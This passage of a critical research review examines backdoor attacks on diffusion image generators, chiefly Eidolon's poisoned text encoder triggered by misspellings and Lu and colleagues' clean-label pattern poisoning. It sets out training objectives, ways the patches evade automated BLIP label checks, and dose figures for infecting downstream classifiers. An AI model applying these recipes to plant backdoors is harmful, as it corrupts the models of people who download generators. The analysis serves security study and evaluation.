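The attacker must still connect the word the user types with the phrase the denoiser has learned. Al Nahian and colleagues do this with an approach similar to that of Struppek and colleagues, who built the Rickrolling attack on text encoders.

The attacker begins with two identical copies of the original text encoder. One copy, T, acts as the teacher and never changes. The other, T′, is the student, which will go into the published generator. The attacker trains the student on two objectives at once. For ordinary prompts w, its vectors should match the teacher's:

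L_clean = average over w of d(T(w), T′(w))

For a prompt v that contains a trigger word, its vectors should match those that the teacher gives for a different prompt, v*, which describes what the attacker wants:

L_trigger = average over v of d(T(v*), T′(v))

Here d measures how far apart two sets of vectors are. Struppek and colleagues use negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the vectors point in the same direction, though they add that the choice of measure is not crucial. The complete objective is

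L = L_clean + β · L_trigger

where β sets how much weight the hidden behaviour gets relative to normal behaviour.

In the running example, v is "a photo of a ct", and v* is a prompt that combines the made-up phrase with the word "dog". After training, the student returns roughly the same vectors for v as the teacher does for v*. The denoiser therefore processes v as it would an ordinary prompt for a dog and a patch, and draws both. The mislabelling happens only afterwards, when the user labels the image according to the prompt they typed.

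An encoder returns the same vectors every time it receives the same prompt, so one trigger prompt can't easily produce a dog one time and a truck the next. To cover nine source classes, the attacker presumably needs several trigger words or phrasings, each tied to a different class. A user who makes only one particular typing error might then get patched pictures only of dogs.

Because the attack depends on both the text encoder and the denoiser, replacing either one could stop it. If the user replaced the text encoder with an original copy, "ct" would be an ordinary misspelling and would not trigger the patch. If the user replaced only the denoiser, the altered encoder would still turn "ct" into a prompt for a dog, but the new denoiser would not have been trained to draw the patch in response to the made-up phrase. The user would get unpatched dogs labelled "cat", which are bad training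 data but don't carry the backdoor. These predictions follow from the mechanism, but the supplement reports no test of either.

Flipping the label may be the easiest part of the attack. Struppek and colleagues needed less than two minutes to insert one backdoor into an encoder, and any collection of English text would do as training data. Li (2025), in *TWIST*, edits a single layer of the encoder directly instead of training it. The edit takes 25 seconds and succeeds 91% of the time on average. However, these attacks only have to control what the generator draws, and don't have to produce a pattern that misleads a checking model and that a classifier then learns from.

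Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders for an attacker to alter. Al Nahian and colleagues trained the two CLIP encoders together but left out the largest, T5-XXL, because of the computing power it needs, citing earlier findings that the generator remains competitive without it. If a user runs the full model, however, the unaltered T5-XXL would still pass on the original prompt, and the supplement includes no test of this case.

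### Whether the generator still behaves normally

The L_clean term is meant to keep the tampered encoder close to the original on prompts without a trigger word. To test this, Al Nahian and colleagues ran 100 prompts for dogs through the original and tampered generators. The encoders' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9706, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They also used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched their prompts, and the tampered generator scored slightly lower than the original, at 0.3079 compared with 0.3129.

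Dog prompts are an easy test, though. When the trigger word is a misspelling of "cat", the prompts most at risk of side effects are those that spell "cat" correctly, since the two spellings are likely to occur in nearly identical sentences. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen, 2026) gives some reason to expect such effects. It describes semantic drift in diffusion models after attacks on their encoders, where the content of the pictures shifts even without a trigger. Adding the generated images still improved the classifiers' clean accuracy, which suggests that any drift in Eidolon was not severe.

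To compare image quality, Al Nahian and colleagues measured the FID between pictures from the original generator and pictures from the tampered one. They report scores of 16.81 for CIFAR-10, 13.82 for CIFAR-100 and 8.31 for TinyImageNet, which they call low. Two batches from the same untampered generator would also differ somewhat, and without the FID between two such batches, it isn't possible to tell how much of these scores comes from the tampering.

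### What the label check shows

Al Nahian and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones matter. Each time, they filtered the generated images with BLIP and trained a ResNet-20 classifier for CIFAR-10 on the images that remained.

| Patch | Images that passed BLIP | ASR after filtering | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, not optimised | 0.50% | 3.36% | 83.11% |
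| Optimised without the VAE | 0.60% | 3.50% | 83.55% |
| Optimised with the VAE (Eidolon) | 97.22% | 99.76% | 83.26% |

The pass rates come from only 180 patched images checked with BLIP, and 97.22% corresponds to 175 of them. One image is 0.56% of that sample, so the other two rates can't be exact counts from it, and the gap between them is too small to mean anything. The difference from Eidolon is large enough that the sample size hardly matters.

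The ASRs in the first two rows are low because the label check had removed nearly every image from which the classifier could have learned the fixed pattern. Classifiers can learn such patterns, as Gu and colleagues found. The table has no matching results for users who skip the check, and a plain pattern might be enough to backdoor their classifiers. The optimised patch matters mainly against users who filter their images.

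The choice of stand-in model also affects how many images pass the BLIP check. When Al Nahian and colleagues optimised the patch against a smaller CLIP model, the share that passed fell from 97.22% to 34.8%. They conclude that more capable models produce patches that evade the check better. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate capability, because the two CLIP models came from different developers and differ in more than size.

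A label check that passes 34.8% of the patched images probably isn't enough to stop the backdoor. If 500 of 10,000 generated images carried the patch, 174 of them would remain after filtering, or about 1.8% of the remaining images if the check discarded nothing else. In a separate test with the stronger patch, Al Nahian and colleagues measured an ASR of 83.53% when 1% of prompts contained a trigger word and 94.21% at 2%. They don't report an ASR for the weaker patch, which might be harder to learn.

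Al Nahian and colleagues also asked BLIP a rather narrow question, whether each picture contained an object of the class on its label. A picture can contain more than one thing, so a model that answers yes to "cat" might also answer yes to "dog". Asking about the other classes, or what the main object is, would be a stricter test. The 97.22% therefore applies to one checking model and one kind of question.

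A person who opened the "cat" folder should see dogs and trucks with a patch on them, since the patched images keep the visual features of the source class, according to Al Nahian and colleagues. The made-up caption for the patch contains the word "noisepattern", which suggests that the patch doesn't look like a cat to people either. The supplement reports no test in which people inspected the images, so the evidence that the attack is stealthy concerns automated checks.

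The mislabelled pictures would be fairly easy to find because they all end up under one label. If 5% of 10,000 images are patched and the ten classes are equally large, then 500 of the 1,000 pictures labelled "cat" show something else. At 0.5%, the lowest share that Al Nahian and colleagues tested, 50 of the 1,000 would be wrong. Someone who looked at 20 random pictures labelled "cat" would still have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. Inspection works best before the pictures are shrunk, since both the object and the patch are harder to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels.

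### Whether the patch would work without the backdoor

Eidolon's patch is optimised to make one vision model output "cat", and it also works on BLIP, which was not used in the optimisation. It might therefore have some effect on an ordinary classifier trained only on clean images. If so, part of the ASR would measure the strength of an adversarial patch, not how well the backdoor spread through the training data.

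Uninfected classifiers do have weaknesses of this kind. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) describes a search for triggers in uninfected models that found patterns resembling a typical member of a class, which the paper calls natural triggers. It also suggests that a small stray pattern is less likely to mislead a classifier when the image is much larger than the pattern, as in ImageNet. Al Nahian and colleagues used small images, and their patch always covers at least a sixteenth of the image.

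The obvious control is to train the same classifier on the same photographs plus images from an untampered generator, put the patch on the same test images, and count how many it classifies as cats. The supplement doesn't include this experiment, but some of its other results give a partial answer.

The closest test of whether a clean classifier resists the patch is the one that used the patch optimised without the VAE, where the attack success rate was 3.5%. The label check had removed almost all the patched images, so the classifier was nearly clean, and a patch designed to look like a cat to CLIP still had little effect on it. However, that patch had also failed to fool BLIP once the generator had drawn it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a clean classifier would resist a patch that does fool BLIP.

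Varying the share of prompts that contain a trigger word gives better evidence. With the finished patch, the ASR was 50.26% when 0.5% of the prompts contained a trigger word and 99.66% when 5% did. If the patch worked entirely by itself, the number of poisoned training images would make no difference. Assuming that extra poison doesn't weaken the attack, the patch alone could account for anywhere from almost none to about half of the successes at the 5% rate, and the rest must come from what the classifier learned.

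Whether the patch fools a clean classifier affects what a user should do about a suspect dataset. If the patch has no effect on a clean classifier, throwing away the generated images and retraining removes the problem. If it fools a clean classifier 40% of the time, for example, retraining would lower the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to 40%. An attacker could still use the patch against the retrained classifier, or against one whose owner had never downloaded the generator.

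## How strongly the mislabelled images infect classifiers

For most of the experiments in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian and colleagues put Eidolon into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then imitated a user with few labelled images. They kept 8% of each dataset's labelled photographs, added a larger number of generated images, and trained twelve classifier designs on the combined sets.

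| Dataset | Labelled photographs | Generated images | Classifier designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 20,000 | the same 7 |
| TinyImageNet | 8,000 | 20,000 | 5 others |

The attack used one target class and nine source classes in each dataset. That covers every class in CIFAR-10 but leaves out 90 in CIFAR-100 and 190 in TinyImageNet.

To measure the ASR, Al Nahian and colleagues put the patch on test photographs, so the backdoor had to carry over from generated images to real ones. They report the median over ten samples of the patch, which keeps one badly drawn sample from distorting the result but hides how much the samples differ. An attacker could try all ten on their own classifier and use the most effective one. The supplement gives no results from repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or so between two networks may be due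 to chance.

### Choosing a different classifier

The attacker doesn't know which network a user will train, so Eidolon is only useful if it infects many kinds of network. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for triggers that were correctly spelled words typical of the target class.

| Classifier | Accuracy, photographs only | Clean accuracy with generated images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 80.01% | 83.03% | 99.08% |
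| ResNet-32 | 80.16% | 83.53% | 99.21% |
| ResNet-44 | 80.47% | 83.61% | 99.63% |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 82.87% | 85.35% | 98.54% |
| VGG16 | 78.74% | 81.09% | 97.76% |
| VGG19 | 79.68% | 82.16% | 97.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.72% | 81.55% | 98.18% |

The average ASR is 98.51%. The Paper Notes summary gives an average of 99.52% for what appears to be the same test with misspellings as trigger words. Every network also became more accurate, by 1.83 to 3.37 percentage points, so a user comparing several networks would have had a reason to keep the generated images each time.

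The other two datasets gave slightly lower rates. On CIFAR-100, the ASR over the nine source classes ranged from 94.67% to 98.22%. On TinyImageNet, three convolutional networks had rates between 96.22% and 98.67%. The summary lists 90.67% for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate. The summary's average for TinyImageNet is 94.36%. If that covers all five networks, the fifth, a transformer called Swin-T, must have had an ASR of about 88%. Transformers may therefore pick up the backdoor a little less readily, but two networks on one dataset are weak evidence.

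The TinyImageNet results are harder to apply to classifiers that people would use. Generated images raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-50-2 from 34.73% to 46.47% and that of ViT-B from 13.24% to 23.67%. These large gains would tempt a user to generate more images, but both classifiers were still wrong more than half the time, so they would have few uses. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 reached only 51.27%. The evidence that Eidolon infects reasonably accurate classifiers comes from CIFAR-10.

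A related gap is the effect of pretraining. Someone with few labels would often start from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tune it. TinyImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet should do far better than 13% on them. The low figure suggests that ViT-B was not pretrained this way, though the supplement leaves this unclear. A pretrained network can already recognise the dog under the patch. It might take longer to learn the false label, or it might learn the patch faster because nothing else in the image explains the label.

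### How many patched images it takes

Al Nahian and colleagues varied the probability that a prompt contains a trigger word and trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for each value. The two middle columns below are calculated for 10,000 generated images in ten equal classes, assuming the probability applies to all prompts.

| Trigger probability | Patched images | Share of the 1,000 "cat" images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
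|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 5% | 50.26% | 83.06% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 83.53% | 83.25% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 20% | 94.21% | 83.00% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 50% | 99.66% | 82.85% |

On this reading, 50 patched images in a training set of 14,000 were enough to make the classifier label about half of the patched test photographs as cats. Doubling the number to 100 added 33 percentage points, but raising it from 200 to 500 added only about five. An attacker therefore gains little from using a large number of patched images, and removing half of them may not protect a user much.

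The classifier's clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points compared with the lower doses, even when half of the pictures labelled "cat" showed something else. The classifier presumably learned to associate the patch with the false label and still recognised unpatched dogs as dogs. But these accuracies are averages over ten classes, and the supplement doesn't give the accuracy for cats alone, where any damage would be easiest to see.

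The text introducing the results of this test gives the share of real labels as 4%, but the rest of the supplement uses 8%. The 4% is probably a mistake, because clean accuracy in the table is about the same as in the tests with 8%, which would be surprising if the user had only half as many photographs. The last row also matches, to two decimal places, the ResNet-20 result in the Paper Notes summary's comparison with earlier attacks.

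### What the trigger probability counts

The supplement does not specify whether the probability covers all prompts or only those for the target class. If it covers only those for the target class, the numbers of patched images would be 5, 10, 20 and 50 instead of 50, 100, 200 and 500.

The first reading is more likely. Al Nahian and colleagues define the quantity as the probability that a trigger word "appears in generation prompts", without restricting it to one class. The matching ResNet-20 results also suggest that a trigger probability of 0.05 is the same as their default poison ratio of 5%, and a poison ratio normally refers to a whole set of images.

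One of their CIFAR-100 tests supports the same conclusion. It used 5,000 generated images, or 50 per class if the classes were equal in size. If the 5% applied only to the target class, the generator would have supplied two or three patched images, yet the ASR was 88.67%. It's hard to believe that a classifier learned the backdoor from so few images among 9,000, unless the patch already fooled it without any training.

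But the first reading is also hard to reconcile with CIFAR-100. Five per cent of 20,000 images is 1,000, but an equal split across 100 classes gives the target class only 200 images, too few to include all the patched ones. Perhaps Al Nahian and colleagues generated extra images for that class or calculated the ratio differently for this dataset. The exact number of patched images in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet experiments is therefore uncertain.

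### Whether users would activate the backdoor by accident

Al Nahian and colleagues cite a misspelling rate of 2.45 to 3 mistakes per 100 words. At that rate, as calculated earlier, accidental misspellings of "cat" would produce at most about 30 patched images among 10,000.

A user would have to misspell "cat" in half of the prompts for cats to produce 500 mislabelled images, which is 17 to 20 times the cited rate. Even 30 is a high estimate, because "cat" is easy to spell.

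The gap grows with the number of classes. If a share m of the prompts for the target class contain a trigger word and there are K classes of equal size, the share of all prompts that contain one is

m ÷ K

It cannot exceed 1 ÷ K, however careless the user is. The table compares the poison ratio that ordinary misspelling would produce, at 3 mistakes per 100 words, with a ratio of 5% of all generated images.

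| Dataset | Prompts for the target class | Patched images from misspellings | Patched images at a 5% poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 6 | 1,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 100 | 3 | 1,000 |

If the trigger probability applied only to prompts for the target class, 30 misspelled prompts out of 1,000 would be a dose of 3%. That is between the tested doses of 2% and 5%, so ordinary carelessness could produce an ASR above 94%. The supplement doesn't give the number of patched images, which is needed to judge how dangerous accidental misspellings are.

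Al Nahian and colleagues deliberately placed the trigger words at regular intervals, which at a probability of 0.05 would mean one prompt in every twenty. Their abstract describes the backdoor as spreading without an active attacker in the downstream training. That is fair as a description of the training, but the researchers chose how often to activate the backdoor. Their ASRs therefore estimate what happens to a user who has already typed the trigger word often enough.

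A user who fills a template from a list of class names could exceed these doses with a single mistake. If the list contained a misspelling of "cat" that the attacker had chosen, all 1,000 generated cat pictures would be patched pictures of other things, which is twice the highest dose tested. The classifier would probably learn the backdoor, but it would have only the 400 real photographs to learn cats from, and its accuracy on cats might fall enough for the user to notice.

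Typical words are a more plausible route. The Paper Notes summary gives "An image of a feline cat" as a prompt that a user might write without suspecting anything. If one cat prompt in ten contained such a word, the share across ten classes would be 1%, the rate at which the ASR was 83.53%. But a useful word must be common in prompts for the target class and rare elsewhere. The ratio of word frequencies described earlier measures only how rare the word is elsewhere. A word that appears in a single cat caption out of 10,000 captions gets the maximum score of 10 but would almost never activate the backdoor.

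Researchers could measure this fairly easily by having several language models or people write prompts for training images, then counting how many prompts contain the attacker's words. The supplement does not include such a count.

### Generating fewer images or adding more photographs

A user might try to limit the damage by generating fewer images. Al Nahian and colleagues tested three amounts of generated images on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20, each time with the same 4,000 photographs.

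| Generated images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 88.67% | 46.52% |
| 10,000 | 93.78% | 48.78% |
| 20,000 | 94.67% | 49.23% |

Generating fewer images lowered the ASR by at most six points, and it also reduced the accuracy that made the images worthwhile. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that more generated data strengthens the backdoor. But with the poison ratio held at 5% and the number of photographs unchanged, a larger batch increases both the number of patched images and their share of the whole training set. The test doesn't separate these effects, so it doesn't show whether 30 patched images would be less dangerous in a set of 100,000 than in a set of 10,000.

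Adding photographs would dilute the patched images, but all the main experiments used 8% of the labels. If a user added 10,000 generated images, 500 of them patched, to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, the patched images would make up 0.83% of the training set. In the dose test, 100 patched images among 14,000 made up 0.71%, and the ASR was 83.53%. The comparison is loose, since the user with more photographs also has far more real cats, but it suggests that a large real dataset wouldn't be enough protection at this dose. Such a user would, however, have less need for generated images.

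### Which classes the attacker can use

The choice of target class made little difference. Al Nahian and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target with ResNet-20, and the ASR ranged from 97.91% for birds to 99.87% for frogs.

They also put the patch on test photographs from classes the attack had not covered, and it had a strong effect on most networks. It should have had little effect on those photographs if the classifier had learned a narrow rule, such as "a dog with this patch is a cat".

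| Dataset | Classifier | ASR over the nine source classes | ASR over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 94.67% | 83.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 97.11% | 84.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-44 | 98.22% | 91.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 94.67% | 69.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 95.89% | 69.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 95.33% | 81.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-2 | 96.78% | 84.85% |
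| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 97.78% | 92.37% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 | 96.22% | 92.75% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 98.67% | 97.61% |

The last column includes the nine source classes, so it slightly overstates the effect on the others. If it covers all 99 CIFAR-100 classes other than the target, the rate for the 90 non-source classes is about 67% for VGG16 and 90.5% for ResNet-44. Both networks had learned to associate the patch itself with the target class. An attacker therefore doesn't need to prepare the generator for every object the patch might appear on, and a user can't assume a class is safe because its generated images look normal.

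Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to capacity, and write that deeper and wider networks consistently spread the effect to more classes. That holds within the ResNet family, but the VGG networks have many times more parameters than ResNet-44 and show the weakest transfer, with the deeper VGG19 slightly below VGG16. Network design therefore seems to matter in some way beyond size.

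### Choosing a different generator

Al Nahian and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two other generators, using ResNet-20 as the classifier each time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same kind of denoiser as version 1.4, gave an ASR of 97.37% and a clean accuracy of 82.67%. The attack needed no basic changes.

With Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the ASR was 91.30% and the clean accuracy 83.15%. This test used only birds as the source class and cats as the target, so its ASR isn't directly comparable with those for nine source classes. It also doesn't show whether a classifier trained with patches only on birds would label a patched truck a cat. The images' occasional graininess and sharp edges might warn a careful user, whereas images from the older generators would not.

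The result is still of some interest because Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow-based generator. Its denoiser learns the direction in which a noisy image should move to become a clean one, instead of estimating the noise. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, reports that the evidence on backdoors that spread through generated data centres heavily on diffusion models, and that it is unclear whether the conclusions transfer to flow-based ones. The result begins to address that question, but it covers only one pair of classes and one small classifier. Users have no good reason yet to treat a newer design as protection, and Al Nahian and colleagues leave improving the attack on such models to later work.

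### Larger images, other tasks and replication

The images in the three datasets are so small that a patch covering a sixteenth of the area is one of their clearest features. A photograph of ordinary size shows the classifier much more detail of the dog, so the dose and the ASR may change. A smaller, less obvious patch on large images would be even further from the tested conditions.

Eidolon's results also cover only classification. Training an object detector requires the location of each object, which a class name in a prompt doesn't supply. The user would have to label the generated images another way, such as by having a person or a second model draw boxes around the objects. Eidolon depends on the user taking the label from the prompt, so it might not transfer to detection without a new way of producing false labels.

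The supplement includes no physical test either. Gu and colleagues put a real Post-it on a real stop sign, whereas Al Nahian and colleagues added their patch to image files. A square sticker that covers a sixteenth of a photograph spans a quarter of its width and height. It would also have to work in different light and from different angles, and those changes are probably much greater than the slight variation among ten samples from a generator.

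No independent group appears to have published a replication since the paper came out in June 2026. Hardware cost is unlikely to be the reason, because Al Nahian and colleagues estimate that a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory could run each stage.

The nearest independent evidence comes from Aiken and colleagues, who used a different attack on a generator that takes class labels and needs no trigger word. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-50 classifiers had ASRs between 90.56% and 96.46% when the generator used a slow sampling method, which removes noise in many small steps. With a faster method, the rates fell to between 49.20% and 69.71%. Classifiers trained on clean data, a control missing from Eidolon's supplement, gave the attacker's answer for only 11% to 12% of the images with the trigger pattern. These results support the general claim that a generator can infect classifiers through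 its images. Eidolon's supplement doesn't compare sampling methods, although a user in a hurry would pick the faster one.

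## Backdoors that need no trigger word

Two other attacks can infect a user's classifier even if the user never types one of Eidolon's trigger words. The Data-Chain Backdoor (Lu et al., December 2025) puts a faint pattern on the generator's pictures of one class and leaves the labels correct. TEMPO-Diffusion (Aiken et al., June 2026) relies on the random noise from which every picture starts. Occasionally, this noise happens to resemble a signal that the generator has learned to react to, and the generator draws a coloured square into the picture.

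### A pattern on every picture of one class

Suppose the target class is "airplane". The attacker takes an ordinary set of labelled photographs, adds the trigger pattern to the airplanes, and leaves all the labels alone. Writing D for the original set and P(x) for the photograph x with the pattern added, the poisoned set is

D* = {(x, y) in D : y ≠ airplane} ∪ {(P(x), airplane) : (x, airplane) in D}

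The first part of D* contains the unchanged photographs of every class except airplanes. The second contains the airplanes, all with the pattern, so nothing in D* would lead a generator trained on it to treat the pattern as separate from the airplane. Lu and colleagues also tested a weaker version in which the attacker adds the pattern to only half of the target class.

The attack then has three stages. In the first, which Lu and colleagues call trigger registry, the attacker trains the generator on D* with the usual objective, estimating the noise added to each picture. In the second, trigger manifestation, the user asks for "an image of an airplane" and gets an airplane with the pattern on it. In the third, the user trains a classifier on these images, and the classifier learns to treat the pattern as evidence of an airplane.

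Every prompt for the target class activates the backdoor, and anyone who wants a classifier for K classes has to request that class. With equal numbers of images per class, the share of prompts that activate the backdoor is therefore 1 ÷ K. With Eidolon, it is m ÷ K, where m is the share of target-class prompts that contain a trigger word. A label check removes none of these images, because they do show airplanes.

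The share of generated images that carry the pattern still depends on K, the number of classes. It is a tenth with ten classes and a hundredth with 100. Lu and colleagues used two classification tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which both have ten classes. The share of the target class's own images that carry the pattern doesn't fall as K grows, and that share may matter more for clean-label poisoning, but finding out would require a test with more classes.

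### How much of the backdoor gets through

For CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues trained a small generator from scratch. It takes a class label instead of a written prompt and works directly on pixels, so it has neither a text encoder nor a VAE. They tried three patterns from earlier research on clean-label poisoning:

- SIG lays faint, regular stripes over the whole picture.
- Narcissus is a more detailed pattern, computed to suit the target class.
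- COMBAT uses a trained network to produce a pattern that adapts to each picture.

They added one generated image for every real photograph and trained a PreAct-ResNet18 classifier on the mixture. The photographs were clean, so half of the pictures labelled with the target class carried the pattern, a poison ratio of 5% for the whole training set. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on photographs they poisoned directly. The table gives the ASR on real test photographs with the pattern.

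| Pattern | Direct poisoning, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Direct poisoning, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |

Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that generated images can preserve a backdoor first planted in real training data and consistently transfer it to classifiers. But in five of the six comparisons, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 15 to 39 percentage points when the backdoor passed through the generator. It rose slightly in the sixth, SIG at a 5% poisoning ratio, possibly in part because there were more poisoned images. If the direct attack used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, 5% means 2,500 poisoned images, whereas the enlarged set of 100,000 contains 5,000.

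The generator also made the attack more sensitive to the share of the target class that was poisoned. When that share dropped from all to half, SIG lost 5 points under direct poisoning and 23 points through the generator. A generator trained on both striped and plain airplanes may draw stripes on fewer pictures or draw them more faintly. Counting the generated images with stripes would help distinguish these explanations, but the results don't include that count.

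Even an attack success rate of 58.61% is a serious problem for the user. The user would also have little reason to suspect a backdoor, because classifiers trained with the poisoned generators had clean accuracies between 94.15% and 94.58%, compared with 93.8% for photographs alone and 94.53% with an untampered generator.

Lu and colleagues measured image quality in two ways and describe both results as stable. The FID was stable, at 8.99 to 9.47 for the poisoned generators and 9.03 for the clean one. But only one class in ten had changed, and an FID for that class alone would have been a more sensitive test. Their other measure, the Inception Score, rises when an independent network classifies each picture confidently and the whole set covers many categories. It was 10.03 for the clean generator and 10.95 to 16.01 for the poisoned ones. A higher score normally means better pictures, but adding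 stripes to pictures of airplanes doesn't improve their quality. The score for SIG also rose with the poison ratio, from 13.18 to 16.01, so the pattern itself probably caused much of the increase.

Correct labels make the attack less effective. Eidolon reached an ASR of 83.53% when about 0.7% of the whole training set carried its patch, but none of the three patterns did as well through the generator at 2.5%. This is only a rough comparison, because the patterns, networks and numbers of real photographs all differ, but it fits the expectation that a classifier learns a pattern less readily when it can already predict the label from the object in the picture.

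### Why coarse patterns survive better

SIG kept its effect, while Narcissus lost more than a third of its own. The CIFAR-10 generator has no VAE to erase fine detail, so the loss must come from how the denoiser learns and reproduces the pattern.

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the order in which a diffusion model forms a picture. During training, the denoiser sees a mixture of the picture x₀ and random noise ε,

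xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. At high t, the noise hides small details, and the denoiser can only learn broad shapes. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so the broad shapes come first. A simple pattern that is the same on every airplane is one of the easiest things to predict from a very noisy picture of an airplane, and the generator settles it early.

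Lu and colleagues generated pictures in only 1, 3, 5, 10, 30 or 50 steps instead of using the full sampling procedure. With three or five steps, the poisoned generators' pictures already showed structures like the trigger pattern, while the airplane in them was still a blur. The pattern became less noticeable as the number of steps increased. They call this Early-Stage Trigger Manifestation. They support it with example pictures but report no measurement of how strong the pattern is at each stage.

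Part of their explanation is that the denoiser learns to camouflage the pattern at the later steps to keep the picture realistic. This is doubtful, because the training objective rewards matching the training pictures, which carry the pattern at full strength. A simpler explanation is that the pattern stays about as strong but becomes harder to see once wings and sky surround it.

Coarse patterns also tolerate mistakes. If a generator draws stripes of wavelength λ but shifts them by d pixels, their correlation with the original stripes is

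cos(2πd ÷ λ)

Shifting a striped pattern by one pixel leaves a correlation of 0.92 with the original if the wavelength is 16 pixels, but −0.5 if it is 3 pixels. A classifier trained on the displaced fine stripes would not recognise the attacker's exact pattern. Narcissus has more fine detail for the generator to get wrong, although its pattern isn't striped. COMBAT is difficult for a different reason, because its pattern changes from picture to picture and the generator has to learn how it changes.

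### Putting the pattern into Stable Diffusion

Most users do not download models like the CIFAR-10 generator, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only text-to-image model in their experiments, on the ten classes of ImageNet-10. This took about one hour on one GPU. Training a latent diffusion model from scratch for 200 classes took 393 hours of GPU time on faster GPUs, or about twenty times as many GPU-hours per class.

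Fine-tuning is cheap because the model already knows how to draw, but the same knowledge makes it resist the pattern. Lu and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- Strong priors: the pretrained model has already learned what a golf ball looks like from a very large number of pictures without the pattern. Leaving out a faint overlay costs it very little under the usual objective.
- VAE compression: the encoder discards faint detail before the denoiser ever sees the picture, so part of the pattern is missing from the training material.
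- Smoothing during denoising: over many steps, the denoiser tends to clean away a weak, regular signal along with the noise.

Their remedy is to add further terms to the training objective. In outline, the attacker minimises

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + ...

where each Lₖ measures one thing the generator should get right and λₖ sets its weight. The obstacles indicate what the terms have to achieve together. They have to make a missing pattern costly, preserve a version of it that survives the VAE, and keep it in place through the steps that would smooth it out, all without spoiling the golf ball. Lu and colleagues attach thresholds to the weights that depend on the denoising step, which allows the balance to change between the early steps and the late ones.

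The attacker has to search for weights that work. They first run a short warm-up with all the terms switched on and derive weights that balance them. They then vary those weights at random, test each set on validation data, and keep the best. This makes the attack more complicated than training on a poisoned dataset. Someone who unknowingly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on poisoned photographs would be using the usual objective, and might pass on a much weaker pattern or none.

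The fine-tuned generator gave an attack success rate of 63.7% with SIG and 46.5% with U-COMBAT, a variant of COMBAT. Lu and colleagues used stronger patterns on the test images than in training. A real attacker could do the same, since they choose what to add to the image they submit. But a stronger pattern is easier to see, and it may change the classifier's output even without a backdoor. The two rates therefore better reflect what an attacker could achieve with a more visible signal than with the generator's faint pattern alone.

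These results are the most relevant to a user who downloads a text-to-image model. They are well below the 99.61% that SIG reached on CIFAR-10, but still high enough to matter, because an uninfected classifier with ten classes and a clean accuracy of about 86% should seldom choose one particular wrong class.

### Users with few photographs or none

Lu and colleagues also imitated a user who has no labelled photographs. They used the unchanged image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and trained only a final layer that assigns the encoder's output to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They set the layer's initial weights to CLIP's encodings of phrases such as "a photo of the airplane", then trained it on 2,000 generated images per class.

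Without any training, CLIP classified 71.57% of the test photographs correctly. Training it on images from a clean generator raised this to 82.95%, and training it on images from the poisoned generators raised it to between 81.55% and 81.74%. The user would see a gain of about ten points either way. The attack success rates were 73.91% for Narcissus, 64.51% for COMBAT and 60.28% for SIG.

SIG went from the strongest pattern to the weakest, although every training image of the target class presumably carried it. The frozen encoder may explain the change, because a classifier trained from scratch can learn to detect stripes, while a final layer trained on top of CLIP can use only the features CLIP already computes. Narcissus is designed around the target class, which was "horse" in this test, so CLIP may respond to it as it responds to parts of a horse. In that case the pattern might partly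 fool a classifier that had never seen a poisoned image, and the ASR would overstate what the generator contributed. Testing the patterned photographs on the classifier trained with clean generated images would settle this, but the zero-shot results include an ASR only for the poisoned classifiers.

In this experiment, a pretrained encoder that the user left unchanged did not prevent the backdoor, though it seems to have changed which pattern works best. The Eidolon experiments left the effect of pretraining unclear.

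In a few-shot test, the user had five photographs and 800 generated images per class. If the generator put the pattern on every image it made of the target class, 800 of the 805 images with that label carried it. The classifier is unlikely to learn from five clean photographs that the object can occur without the pattern. Lu and colleagues show the ASR for this test only in a chart, so it can't be compared precisely with the ASR in the other settings.

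### A backdoor that random noise activates

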